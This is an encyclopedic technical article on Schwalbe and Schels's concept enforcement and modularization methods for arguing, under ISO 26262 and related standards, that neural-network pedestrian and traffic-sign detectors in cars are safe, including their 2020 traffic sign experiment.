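# Gesina Schwalbe and Martin Schels on concept enforcement and modularization for ISO 26262 safety arguments about neural networks

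## Safety cases under ISO 26262 and why neural networks strain them

Concept enforcement and modularization are two methods for arguing that a neural network in a car is safe enough to use. Gesina Schwalbe and Martin Schels proposed them in January 2020 for software that must meet ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Concept enforcement trains or fine-tunes a network to represent chosen things that people can name, such as a head or a digit, and to obey rules about them. Modularization splits a trained network into smaller networks at internal outputs that people can interpret.

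An emergency brake assistant, the guiding example in Schwalbe's *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), shows why such methods would be useful. A camera films the street, and a neural network draws boxes around the pedestrians and cyclists in each image. Other software estimates distances and tracks the boxes over time, and a final component decides whether to brake. If the network misses a pedestrian, the car may not brake and may hit them. If it reports a pedestrian who is not there, the car may brake without cause and be hit from behind. The manufacturer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable before the car goes on sale, although no engineer wrote down how the network recognises a person.

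Schwalbe did this work as a doctoral researcher at the German car supplier Continental, in its artificial intelligence and robotics laboratory in Regensburg. Schels worked in the same laboratory and was one of her mentors. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg supervised the doctorate. Schwalbe and Schels published two papers in January 2020, one surveying safety methods for machine learning and one proposing the two methods. Schwalbe states in her dissertation that all the content of both papers was hers and that Schels helped with writing style and focus. According to her web page, she has been a tenured junior professor at Ulm University since April 2026.

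### What ISO 26262 requires

ISO 26262 adapts the more general standard IEC 61508 to cars. Its first edition appeared in 2011 and its current one in 2018. A third is in progress, with ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* at the working draft stage. The standard covers both random hardware failures and systematic faults, which designers or developers introduce unintentionally. Programming errors are the usual example. Schwalbe and Schels also count the errors a network learns in training as systematic faults.

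Engineers first identify hazards, which are potential sources of harm to people. For the brake assistant, these are unexpected braking and failure to brake. Engineers then rate how likely the dangerous situation is, how badly it could injure someone, and how well the people involved could still prevent the harm. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least stringent requirements) to D (most stringent). Functions below level A need only ordinary quality management.

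Each hazard leads to a safety goal, a safety requirement for the whole vehicle function. Engineers refine the goals into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally hardware and software requirements. The integrity level passes down with them, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. The process can be drawn as a V, with the left arm descending from requirements through design to code and the right arm rising through tests of single units, the assembled software and the whole system.

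Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in the standard for software alone, from coding guidelines to ways of deriving test cases. They also point out that the standard relies on rigorous development to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, rather than on measuring the software's error rate and pushing it below a limit. A high score on a test set, the evidence machine learning engineers normally give that a network is good, therefore covers only part of what an assessor expects.

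### Malfunction and performance limits

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) confines ISO 26262 to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, such as a detector missing a pedestrian because a programming error corrupts every hundredth image. But a network can also fail to recognise a person in an unusual costume at dusk when every component works as built. That hazard belongs to ISO 21448, published in full as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which deals with insufficient specifications and insufficient performance. ISO 21448 applies in particular to emergency intervention systems that depend on complex sensors and algorithms, and it excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

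In a trained network, development faults are hard to distinguish from limits of the technique. Badly learned weights can be regarded as either, and the literature contains both views. The January 2020 proposal refers to systematic faults under ISO 26262. Schwalbe's dissertation draws on both standards and refers to "insufficiencies" of neural networks, meaning properties inherent to the technology that count against using it in safety-critical applications.

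A practical reason to stay with ISO 26262 was that the draft of the other standard had no counterpart to its detailed requirements on software development. When Salay and Czarnecki looked at the draft in 2018, it handled performance limits through hazard analysis and tests of the whole vehicle. ISO's dedicated document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, came only in 2024. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

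### The safety case and its notation

The manufacturer gathers the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment. The steps of the argument may be strict deductions or probabilities, and some are no more than qualitative judgements. Schwalbe sorts the usual evidence roughly as follows:

- Field experience: the same element has already run safely on the road for long enough. Even for a mass-produced part this can take years, so a new technology cannot offer it.
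- Design: the system contains safeguards such as redundancy and monitoring, and its software units are simple, comprehensible, robust and easy to modify.
- Process: the developers followed established good practice, with fixed review cycles.
- Verification: people have inspected the software or walked through it step by step, testers have run it on selected inputs, or a formal method has proved that it obeys a rule written in a mathematical language.

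In *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, a later talk for Continental, Schwalbe (2023) adds that a method's results count as evidence only if the method measures what the claim is about, has a record of working, and suits the system at hand. A claim about performance also needs representative test data and a statistically significant result.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in goal structuring notation (GSN). A very small tree for the brake assistant could look like this:

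- **Goal:** The brake assistant is acceptably safe to operate in city traffic.
  - **Strategy:** Argue over each hazard separately.
    - **Sub-goal:** The assistant fails to brake for a pedestrian only at an acceptably low rate.
      - **Evidence:** Results of tests on recorded street scenes.

A real tree has many more branches, as well as side nodes for the context of a claim, assumptions, and justifications. In this tree, the important assumption would be that the recorded scenes resemble the streets where the car will drive. If they contain no rainy nights, even perfect test results leave the sub-goal unsupported. Writing the assumption in the tree doesn't show that it is true, but it helps an assessor find it.

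### Why modular design matters

ISO 26262 defines an architecture as a representation that identifies a system's building blocks, their boundaries and their interfaces, and allocates requirements to the blocks. Many of the standard's procedures depend on that allocation. In the brake assistant, for example, one requirement can specify how accurate the distance estimator must be, and another can limit how many pedestrians the detector misses. Engineers can then check each part against its own requirement. When the whole system fails a test, they can trace the failure to one part or to the interaction between two parts.

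Modularity also has commercial value for a supplier. Under the standard, a company can develop an element without knowing which vehicle it will go into, provided that the safety requirements on the element are clear. If two sufficiently independent elements redundantly serve the same safety goal, engineers may also assign each a less stringent integrity level than a single element would need.

All of this assumes that someone can describe what crosses each interface. That is easy between the detector and the distance estimator, because the detector passes on boxes with coordinates. The detector also has internal interfaces, but they carry a different kind of content.

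### What a layer of a convolutional network outputs

The networks in question are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the usual kind for images. An image enters as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the grid. At every position a filter multiplies the numbers in a small neighbourhood by its learned weights and adds up the products. Many networks then replace negative results by zero. For filter *k* at position (*i*, *j*) the output is

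a_k(i, j) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(u, v, c) · x(i + u, j + v, c))

where *x* is the input, *w_k* holds the filter's weights and *b_k* is a learned constant. The sum runs over the offsets (*u*, *v*) within the neighbourhood and over the input channels *c*, which in the first layer are the three colours.

Each filter produces a grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values where the image contains the pattern the filter responds to. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 maps, and the next layer takes the whole stack as input. The 64 numbers at each position form a vector that describes the corresponding patch of the image. In deeper layers, the patches are larger and the grid is usually coarser. The last layers turn the numbers into class scores or bounding boxes.

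For a single image, 64 maps on a grid of 12 by 12 positions hold 9,216 numbers. Training produced the network's weights automatically, and nobody has assigned a meaning to any of these numbers. Schwalbe notes that a network usually spreads its information out, so one unit helps encode several things at once. The vector at a position may well contain the information that a head is there without any single number in it standing for "head".

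### How neural networks weaken the evidence

The standard's methods work for ordinary software partly because it meets a few unstated conditions. Schwalbe and Schels make these conditions explicit and show how neural networks violate them.

The strain is most visible in testing. A tester tries a finite number of inputs and infers that the software behaves similarly on the inputs in between. This inference is sound only if the output doesn't change unexpectedly between tested inputs and the tester knows what influences it. A change to an image that no human would notice can turn a neural network's correct output into a wrong one, so a correct result on one image is weak evidence even about nearly identical images. Testers also can't be sure what influences the output, because networks learn whatever correlations the training data contain. For instance, a detector might rely on the pavement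 under a pedestrian's feet, and testers who vary only clothing and weather would not find out.

Testers also need a description of the inputs to know what to cover, and none exists for street scenes. Salay and Czarnecki argue that rules can only partly specify a category such as pedestrian. Training images cannot supply the rest of the specification, because a specification covers every possible input and the images are a finite sample. Rare and dangerous situations may be scarce in that sample, and streets can change after the images are collected.

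Formal verification faces a related obstacle because people express what they know about pedestrians in words, such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle" and "heads are usually attached to a person." The network receives only pixels and has no variable for "eye" that a rule could refer to. A solver can prove that an output stays within bounds when pixel values change slightly, but it cannot check a rule about eyes. Existing solvers were also slow on large networks and could handle only some types of network.

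Inspection works even less well for neural networks. Borg, Englund and colleagues point out in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019) that a modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights. A reviewer learns next to nothing from reading them. Code coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly tests have exercised a program, does not help either, because a typical CNN runs the same arithmetic for every image, so a single image exercises nearly all of the code. After workshops with Swedish automotive experts, Borg and colleagues concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks).

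A neural network is typically one large learned block, which conflicts with the modular design described above. Engineers also cannot repair it locally. When an ordinary program mishandles a special case, an engineer adds a check for that case and leaves the rest alone. Correcting a network means training it further, which changes weights that many other behaviours share. Schwalbe concludes that every round of retraining requires a complete new verification. The development process also provides little evidence of safety, because the industry had not yet agreed on good practice for developing such networks.

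Some of the usual safety evidence is still available for neural networks. Many of the standard's methods suit the conventional code that runs the network, and engineers can add monitoring or redundancy at system level without understanding the weights. But a second network provides real redundancy only if it makes mistakes on different images from the first, which is hard to ensure.

Salay and Czarnecki tried to quantify the loss. They judged which of the standard's verification and testing methods would still apply if a specification was missing, or if nobody could interpret the model. They gave methods that the standard highly recommends twice the weight of those it only recommends, and averaged the result over the four integrity levels.

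| Condition | Verification methods still applicable | Testing methods still applicable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but no interpretable model | 26% | 97% |

The figures rest on Schwalbe and Schels's reading of each method, not on trials of the methods. They did not score a system that lacks both a specification and interpretability, as the pedestrian detector does. By their scoring, at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods could still apply to it.

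They also thought that a person doing a walkthrough of a pedestrian classifier could still spot bad logic without a specification, because everybody is an expert on what pedestrians look like. To do so, the person must be able to follow the classifier's internal workings, and Schwalbe and Schels concentrated on this part of the problem.

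## 2019 to 2020: dividing the safety goal for a neural network into smaller claims

The claim that a neural network is safe is too broad to test or prove directly, so engineers have to divide it into smaller claims that they can support with evidence. Schwalbe and Schels (2019) made a first attempt at this in *Strategies for Safety Goal Decomposition for Neural Networks*, written for an October symposium on computer science in cars. They named four safety aspects that neural networks introduce: how representative the test cases are, how robust the network is, what it represents internally and what logic it uses, and how the system detects failures. They also proposed a general argument structure covering all four, with possible sources of evidence.

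### The goal tree of January 2020

Three months later, Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, published a goal tree with a place for each aspect. Without its strategy nodes, and with their numbering, it looks like this:

- G1: The system based on the neural network is acceptably safe to operate.
  - G2: The developers followed the standard.
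  - G3: The system prevents, detects and mitigates the faults that remain.
  - G4: The probability of a systematic fault in the network is low.
    - G5: The network performs safely on a representative test set.
    - G6: The network uses correct concepts and relations.
      - G8: It uses the essential concepts.
      - G9: It applies sensible reasoning.
        - G10: It includes domain knowledge.
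        - G11: The rules that engineers extract from it are sensible.
    - G7: The network is robust.

G2 belongs to the process argument, which concerns how people developed the network. Schwalbe and Schels also put modularization in the process argument. They thought the effort of arguing safety grows exponentially with a network's size, so an overly complex network needs splitting or simplifying. The remaining goals form the product argument, which concerns the finished network. They included G3 because they expected that systematic faults would probably remain after development, so the surrounding system has to deal with them.

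The three branches under G4 correspond to three ways a network can fail: it may generalise badly because its training data were unrepresentative, have a wrong internal representation or logic, or react to tiny changes in the input. Engineers test the network on systematically collected cases for G5 and check its behaviour under all relevant disturbances of the image for G7. Schwalbe and Schels don't develop these two branches further and concentrate on G6. They claim that because street scenes are so varied, an assessor also needs evidence that the network's internal structure is sensible, meaning that experts judge it beneficial or necessary for the task. For example, a network that classifies speed limit signs must be able to tell digits apart.

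Some methods for G6 already existed. Attribution analysis marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and feature visualization shows what a unit inside the network responds to. Both support G8. Rule extraction supports G11 by turning the network's behaviour, on single images or as a whole, into rules that a person can read and judge. For G10, engineers can take rules they already hold to be true and try to prove that the network obeys them, or penalise violations during training.

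Schwalbe and Schels saw a gap at G8 because the existing methods were only qualitative. A heat map may convince a reviewer that the network responded to a pedestrian's head in one image, but it doesn't measure how reliably the network recognises heads across a test set. Schwalbe and Schels built on two earlier papers that had suggested ways to measure this, and proposed concept analysis and enforcement to provide the missing quantitative evidence.

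### From a hazard to a leaf of the tree

An example in Schwalbe's dissertation shows what the G6 branch is for. A parked car hides all of a pedestrian except the head, which is clearly visible. The network does not associate heads with persons, so it fails to detect the pedestrian and the approaching car does not brake.

The hazard is failure to brake, and the fault behind it falls under G4. Tests under G5 will expose the fault only if the test set contains enough people hidden up to the neck, and a random sample of street scenes may contain very few. Robustness checks under G7 may not help, because the network's output is stable if it misses the person in the original image and in every slightly altered copy.

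Under G8, engineers would check whether the network represents heads internally. If it doesn't, they have probably found the cause. If it does, the network may still not use that representation to detect people, so the engineers also need G10, with a rule such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian", an example from the January 2020 paper. If all these checks miss the fault, the safeguards under G3, such as a second sensor, have to catch it.

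### Three types of insufficiency

Later in 2020, Schwalbe and six co-authors, including engineers from Bosch, Valeo and Volkswagen, revised the tree in a German government-funded project on safe AI for automated driving. The January tree had divided G4 by methods of finding faults. In *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, Schwalbe, Knie, Sämann and colleagues (2020) instead divided the argument by the networks' weaknesses, which they called DNN insufficiencies. One of these, the opacity of networks, only makes faults harder to find, but three others can cause errors directly.

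Schwalbe's dissertation defines the three by the test data that trigger them. Engineers first choose a reference distribution, a population of images on which the network should do well. By default this is the distribution of the training data. An insufficiency then has its own associated distribution, on which the network does considerably worse because of that insufficiency. The type depends on how the two distributions differ:

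- Simple performance issues: the images differ in a few attributes that people can name, such as darkness or rain. A network that already does badly on the reference images also belongs here.
- Faulty internal representation or logic: the images on which the network fails follow a rule, such as "only the head is visible". Biased training data might also teach a network to report a pedestrian below every traffic light.
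- Lack of robustness: the images differ in ways that carry no meaning for a human viewer, such as a faint noise pattern.

Each type leads to one top-level safety requirement. To meet the first, engineers describe the target domain by attributes such as age, occlusion and weather, and argue for safety across every relevant attribute and combination. To meet the second, they show that the network represents relevant concepts and reasons correctly with them. They can either verify concepts and rules chosen in advance or extract and inspect what the network has learned. To meet the third, they make separate arguments about deliberate attacks, changes in the sensor setup and realistic noise.

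Failure detection, which was part of the 2019 abstract, is again a source of evidence, now in the form of system-level safeguards. For instance, a monitor might reject an output in which a pedestrian vanishes while in clear sight. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues concluded that verification and validation alone cannot give enough confidence, and that good development practice cannot fully make up for this without field experience. They therefore wanted to combine evidence from development, testing and system safeguards, but did not settle how much each method contributes.

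The companion survey of January 2020, *A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Based Systems*, started from the methods available for producing evidence and sorted them by phase of development. According to Schwalbe, its open challenges included building expert knowledge into models, validating that data are representative and models are diverse, and inspecting models with provable guarantees, the challenge her dissertation took up.

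### How well the argument holds

A safety case organised by fault type can miss any type that its writers did not think of. Schwalbe criticises an earlier catalogue of safety concerns for collecting experience without arguing that the collection is complete. She says that her own work supplies such an argument, based on a thorough study of the literature and on the classification by test data. That classification is broad, because two sets of images can differ only in ways that people can name or in ways that they can't. Its types overlap, though, since the dissertation treats rain both as an attribute of the scene and as a source of noise. The bigger difficulty is that even if the three types are complete, the list of faults to check may not be, because engineers still have to identify the attributes, concepts and disturbances within each type that matter on an open road. Schwalbe, Knie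 and colleagues acknowledge that identifying all the relevant disturbances remains a challenge.

G4 also doesn't specify how low a "low" probability is. Schwalbe's dissertation describes three general principles for accepting risk:

- Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For a new technology, this presupposes a thorough understanding of it and some notion of best practice.
- Make the new system at least as safe as a comparable existing one, here a car with a human driver.
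- Do not raise a person's yearly risk of death by more than a set percentage.

None of them yields an error rate for a pedestrian detector. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the missing steps for stop signs. He starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so later software has several chances to detect it. He uses this, the car's speed and its braking distance to derive a requirement that the network detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. He combines this requirement with limits on false detections and on position errors (1.2 metres) to set a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and locates objects. For G6, a similar derivation would have to connect the rate of missed pedestrians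 with how well the network represents heads, but Schwalbe and Schels do not provide one.

A search for faults also does not necessarily show that few remain. Ordinary testing can at least put an upper bound on the failure rate. If a network handles *n* independent and representative images without a failure, its true failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is about 0.05 when *p* = 3/*n*. Three thousand such images would support a failure rate below one in 1,000. However, consecutive frames from one drive are not independent, and the bound does not apply to streets unlike those in the sample.

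No such calculation exists for concepts and rules. Proving that a network obeys the head rule excludes one fault but leaves the number of other faults unknown. Schwalbe also concedes that engineers usually cannot trace a single error to particular training images, which makes it harder to argue that they have removed its cause. She proposes combining different kinds of evidence and adding safeguards outside the network. This is reasonable, but it moves part of the burden from G4 to G3.

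It is also unclear which standard applies. If the network misses the half-hidden pedestrian because a labelling tool deleted such people from the training data, the error is a systematic fault under ISO 26262. If everyone did the work as planned and the network still failed to learn the connection, the case looks more like a performance limit under ISO 21448. Schwalbe points out that the 2019 draft of ISO 21448 was not specific to any technology and did not cover problems particular to neural networks, so neither standard provided a ready-made safety argument.

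### AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and current practice

The best-known guidance from the same period is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. Its six stages cover scoping, safety requirements, data, model development, verification and operation. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025) describes AMLAS as a systematic process with ready-made safety case patterns and reports their application to a neural object detector. Schwalbe objects that AMLAS breaks down existing safety requirements but doesn't systematically derive the ones specific to neural networks. Her insufficiency types could supply these, while AMLAS covers the data and the development process in more detail than her trees do.

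ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, largely settles which standard applies. It adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. In the stop sign example, Hawkins treats the detector's learned errors as functional insufficiencies and leaves classic systematic faults to ISO 26262. On that reading, most of what Schwalbe and Schels placed under G4 now falls under ISO 21448.

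ISO/PAS 8800 sets out principles for a project-specific assurance argument but does not specify how low the risk must be. ISO explains that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on acceptable remaining risk. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes a risk limit for the vehicle that engineers have already translated into targets for the AI component. The framework argues that no such translation exists for cars that drive themselves while a human stands by to take over.

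Evidence about internal concepts is optional under these rules. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) examined the requirements for explanations in AMLAS and the three ISO documents, and found that safety standards describe the required outcome but leave the method open. ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property, but only in an informative, non-binding annex. The most demanding criterion that Priyadershi and colleagues derived requires a directed chain of cause and effect from a triggering condition, such as glare, to hazardous behaviour, though they note that this strict reading of "causal" is their own interpretation. A readout that detects heads would not provide that chain on its own, but it might supply one link.

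Some requirements allow for concept evidence. As Hawkins restates them, developers must provide confidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties, and must analyse its architectural elements where this is reasonably practicable. Another informative annex covers how to identify software units within systems based on neural networks, which is the problem that modularization addresses. Hawkins's own argument uses other evidence: performance thresholds, data checks, a log of development decisions, and tests on an independently prepared dataset. For example, his chosen model keeps the required score of 0.90 in artificial haze up to half the maximum disturbance. These steps correspond to G2, G5 and G7, and none requires interpreting the network's internal outputs.

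*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) relies mostly on G3. It proposes a monitor that detects the AI component's failures while the car is driving and switches to a safe state, so that the safety case can hold even if the network fails without warning. This avoids having to understand the network, but only for failures that the monitor can recognise. To catch the half-hidden pedestrian, the monitor would need some sign of the person that does not depend on the network's mistaken output.

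The rules may still change. The Serbian standards institute lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision and records in a separate entry that a proposal for a second part ended in March 2026.

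## January 2020: the two methods and the traffic sign experiment

Schwalbe and Schmid first presented concept enforcement and modularization in a six-page doctoral proposal of September 2019, *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case*. They suggested giving a network intermediate outputs that people can interpret, either by finding them in the trained network or by enforcing them. They expected that engineers could then write formally verifiable requirements about these outputs, and that the network would divide into modules that are less complex to assess. Schwalbe's paper with Schels four months later added a definition, a workflow for each method and a small experiment.

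### Concepts as directions in a layer's output

A concept in this paper is a class of real objects, such as "foot", or an attribute, such as "hairy". It must also have real-world relations to other concepts, such as being a part or a kind of another concept. Schwalbe and Schels look for a direction in the space of a layer's output vectors that corresponds to the concept.

Suppose a layer has only two filters, with outputs *a*₁ and *a*₂. If the positions that show a foot mostly satisfy 2*a*₁ + *a*₂ > 3 and the other positions mostly do not, then the line 2*a*₁ + *a*₂ = 3 separates "foot" from "not foot". The vector (2, 1) is perpendicular to that line and points to the "foot" side. With 64 filters the line becomes a 63-dimensional plane, but the principle is the same. A concept embedding is the normal vector *w* of a plane that separates "concept" from "not concept" in the layer's output.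 To read out the concept, a small concept model computes

p(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a − t))

where *a* is the layer's output and *t* is a threshold. The result lies between 0 and 1. Training the concept model on labelled images yields both *w* and *t*, and leaves the original network as it was.

The idea builds on three earlier methods. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues published Network Dissection, which compares the activation maps of single units with labelled image regions. They found that single units often correspond to concepts. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues published TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which trains a linear classifier on a layer's output and uses the classifier's normal vector to measure how a concept influences a decision. That year Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi also published Net2Vec, which combines many filters to mark where in an image a concept appears.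 In this earlier work, similar concepts also had similar vectors, and most of a vector's entries could often be zero.

Schwalbe and Schels generalised the definition from a single layer to any set of neurons that do not feed into one another. They also listed what engineers could measure with it: how well the best embedding detects its concept, whether the network detected the concept in a given image, and how strongly the concept influences the network's decision.

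### Concept enforcement in five steps

The workflow begins with choosing concepts and relations that matter for the task. Schwalbe and Schels suggest drawing them from programs that generate artificial street scenes, which already need a catalogue of the objects in a street and how they relate, or from networks trained on similar tasks. Those networks may have learned useful concepts, which engineers can find by testing for predefined ones or by extracting recurring patterns and naming them by hand.

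The chosen concepts and relations then become the vocabulary of a formal language, and engineers use it to write rules. The paper gives examples of several kinds:

- Physical plausibility: "pedestrians usually don't fly".
- Hierarchy: "children and adults are pedestrians" and "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian".
- Performance: pedestrian detection does not depend on the colour of clothing.
- Safe states: planned trajectories keep a safe distance from obstacles.

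These sentences are not yet formal. A strict version of the head rule could be "wherever the head output exceeds 0.5, the network reports a pedestrian there". This drops the word "usually", so a mannequin's head in a shop window now breaks the rule. The clothing rule compares performance across many images, so it suits a statistical test better than a proof about one output. Schwalbe and Schels leave formalizing the rules to people who know the application.

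In the fourth step, a solver tries to prove each rule or find a counterexample. Some solvers calculate upper and lower bounds on what the network can output. Others handle more general linear constraints but accept only certain networks. Solvers have improved greatly since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* for networks from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network, the image classifier VGGNet-16, and 66 of 72 properties of a simplified object detector that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. It did worse on networks with binary weights trained on German traffic signs, where it proved none of the 45 properties and found counterexamples to 36.

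Size alone therefore no longer rules out a proof, but most of the competition's image properties concern small changes to one known image, whereas the head rule is supposed to hold for every street image. Some of the competition's other properties cover a network's whole range of inputs, for instance in a set of control tasks, but those networks have only two to six inputs.

If a rule fails, the last step is to enforce it. Engineers can retrain the network on the counterexamples, add a penalty for violations to its training objective, or train it to output the concept alongside its main task. Schwalbe and Schels cite studies in which related concepts or rules improved a network's performance, and infer that engineers can enforce concepts by fine-tuning without loss of accuracy. They didn't test this. Retraining changes the layer that the concept model takes as input, so engineers would have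 to check the concept model again before repeating the proof.

### Modularization in six steps

Engineers could build a network from fixed modules at the start. Schwalbe and Schels instead want to find modules that a trained network already contains, using this workflow:

1. Identify the concepts that the network has learned.
2. Prune its connections radically by pushing weights towards zero during training and deleting the small ones.
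3. Examine the remaining connections to find an abstraction network, which computes the concepts, and an interpretation network, which uses them.
4. Split the network at the interface between the two.
5. Evaluate the result and retrain parts of it if necessary.
6. Assess the safety of the smaller parts.

The workflow is recursive, so engineers can split a part again if it is still too complex. In a speed limit sign classifier, the abstraction network might turn pixels into digits and their positions, and the interpretation network might turn a "3" followed by a "0" into "30 km/h". Engineers could test the first network on digits and inspect the second, much smaller network separately.

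Pruning comes before the split because, in a typical network, nearly every unit in one layer connects to many units in the next. Cutting such a network anywhere would leave a wide interface and modules that share many neurons. Removing connections first improves the chance of finding a narrow place to cut.

### The traffic sign experiment

Both workflows depend on finding good concept embeddings, which is what Schwalbe and Schels tested. They took 15 classes from a public dataset of German traffic signs, scaled the images to 48 by 48 pixels, and trained a classifier with four convolutional blocks followed by three fully connected layers. It reached 98.2% accuracy. The concepts were the digits on five kinds of speed limit sign. Because the signs look so uniform, they could label the digit's area at the same place on every sign of a class. The published results are for the digit "3".

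The concept model's input was a window 3 positions wide and 4 high on the output of the third convolutional block. Net2Vec uses one position at a time, which wasn't enough here because the window has to cover the whole digit, or at least enough to identify it. The lower halves of a "3" and a "5", for example, look the same. Schwalbe and Schels also changed the training target from whether each pixel belongs to the concept, as in Net2Vec, to whether a position is the centre of a window containing the digit.

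They scored the result by set intersection over union (set IoU):

set IoU = (Σ M_true · M_pred + 1) / (Σ (M_true + M_pred − M_true · M_pred) + 1)

Here *M_true* is 1 for pixels in the labelled digit area and 0 elsewhere, *M_pred* is the prediction for the same pixel, and the sums run over all pixels of all test images. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose a test set has two images, each with a digit area of 20 pixels. The model marks 15 pixels in the first, 10 of them correctly, and 5 in the second, all correctly. The intersection is 10 + 5 = 15 pixels and the union is 25 + 20 = 45, so the set IoU is 16/46, or about 0.35. If a third image has no digit and the model marks 10 pixels in it, the union grows to 55 and the score falls to 16/56, or about 0.29.

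Schwalbe and Schels compared several loss functions, the quantities that training minimises, and ran each setup ten times. In half of the setups they first pretrained the concept model to detect whether a window contained the digit, using equal numbers of windows with and without it. Mean accuracy after this pretraining was 91%. The table gives the mean set IoU for the main losses and for the best variant of a loss taken from Net2Vec's source code.

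| Loss function | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Best variant of the Net2Vec loss | 0.386 | 0.200 |
| Set IoU | 0.264 | 0.325 |

Binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, gave the best result with pretraining but barely worked without it. Schwalbe and Schels suspect that the standard losses give too little weight to how far a predicted centre is from the true one. Training directly on set IoU reduces this problem and gave the best result without pretraining. The ranking at the top is less certain because the variance between runs was below 0.004, so the standard deviation could be as high as 0.06, more than the gap between 0.473 and 0.423.

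The scores also depend on how predictions are converted into areas. Before scoring, Schwalbe and Schels enlarged each predicted centre to the size of a digit. Without this enlargement, and with its outputs rounded to 0 or 1, the model trained on set IoU scored 0.093 instead of 0.325.

In every setup that converged, Schwalbe and Schels could set more than half of the concept vector's weights to zero without reducing performance, and doing so sometimes improved it. This is encouraging for modularization because a concept that depends on few of a layer's outputs is easier to separate from the rest.

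The experiment shows that the outputs of a small classifier contain enough information to locate a "3" roughly. This is an easy case because the 30 km/h sign is the only speed limit sign in the dataset that contains a "3", so the concept nearly coincides with a class the network had already learned to recognise. A result for "0", which several signs share, would be better evidence of whether the network represents digits as separate parts.

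Schwalbe and Schels called the experiment a minimal example and named pedestrian detection as the next step. The experiment tested only concept analysis. They did not enforce a concept, split the network or run a solver, and they reported no measurement of how much the digit influenced the classification.

### Whether the network uses the concept

That last measurement matters because a concept model can find information that the rest of the network does not use, such as the visible head of the half-hidden pedestrian.

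Schwalbe and Schels propose the directional derivative, taken from TCAV, to measure how much a concept influences the output. If *f*(*a*) is the network's pedestrian score as a function of the layer's output, the derivative along the concept embedding is

D_w f(a) = ∇f(a) · w / |w|

The derivative measures how fast the score changes when the layer's output moves slightly in the concept's direction. If the later layers do not use that direction, the derivative is zero, however well the concept model works. This answers part of the objection, but the derivative can overstate or understate the concept's influence on the score.

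Suppose one unit responds to heads and another to shoulders, and the two nearly always appear together in the training images. A concept model for "head" may then learn the vector (1, 1), which mixes both units. If the pedestrian score depends only on the shoulder unit, the derivative along this vector is still about 0.71. An engineer would conclude that the network uses heads, but the network would still miss the person behind the parked car. The derivative can also be near zero for a decisive concept, because a score close to its maximum hardly reacts to small changes. Each derivative applies to only one image, so engineers would need to examine many images, including rare ones.

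Proving the head rule would settle the matter more directly. If every layer output that the concept model classifies as "head" leads to a detection, how the network gets there no longer matters. However, the proof would depend on the concept model.

### What a proof about a concept output covers

A solver can prove that if the concept model reports a head, the network reports a pedestrian. The safety case needs the same statement about actual heads, which differs from the proven one whenever the concept model is wrong.

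Cheng, Huang and colleagues met this problem in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, where they tested a very similar method on a network developed by Audi. The network takes a camera image and computes the next point for the car to steer towards. They trained a second, small network to recognise properties of the scene, such as a right bend in the road, from the outputs of a layer near the end of the first network. They could then prove, under certain conditions, that the first network's output never steers the car far to the left when the small network detects a right bend, but not the stronger rule that it never steers the car straight ahead in that case.

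Their proof is exact only if the small network makes no mistakes. Let γ be the probability that an image has the property but the small network misses it. The proof does not cover these images, so Cheng and colleagues claim only a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ. This guarantee also requires that the main network behaves safely on all the training images that the small network missed.

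The guarantee can sound stronger than it is when applied to the head rule. If 30% of images contain a head and the concept model misses 10% of those, γ is 0.03 and the guarantee is 97%. But the proof covers only 90% of the images that matter, those with a head. The missed heads are probably the small, dark or partly covered ones, where the detector is also most likely to fail. A set IoU of 0.473 can't be converted into a value for γ, because it measures overlapping areas rather than missed objects.

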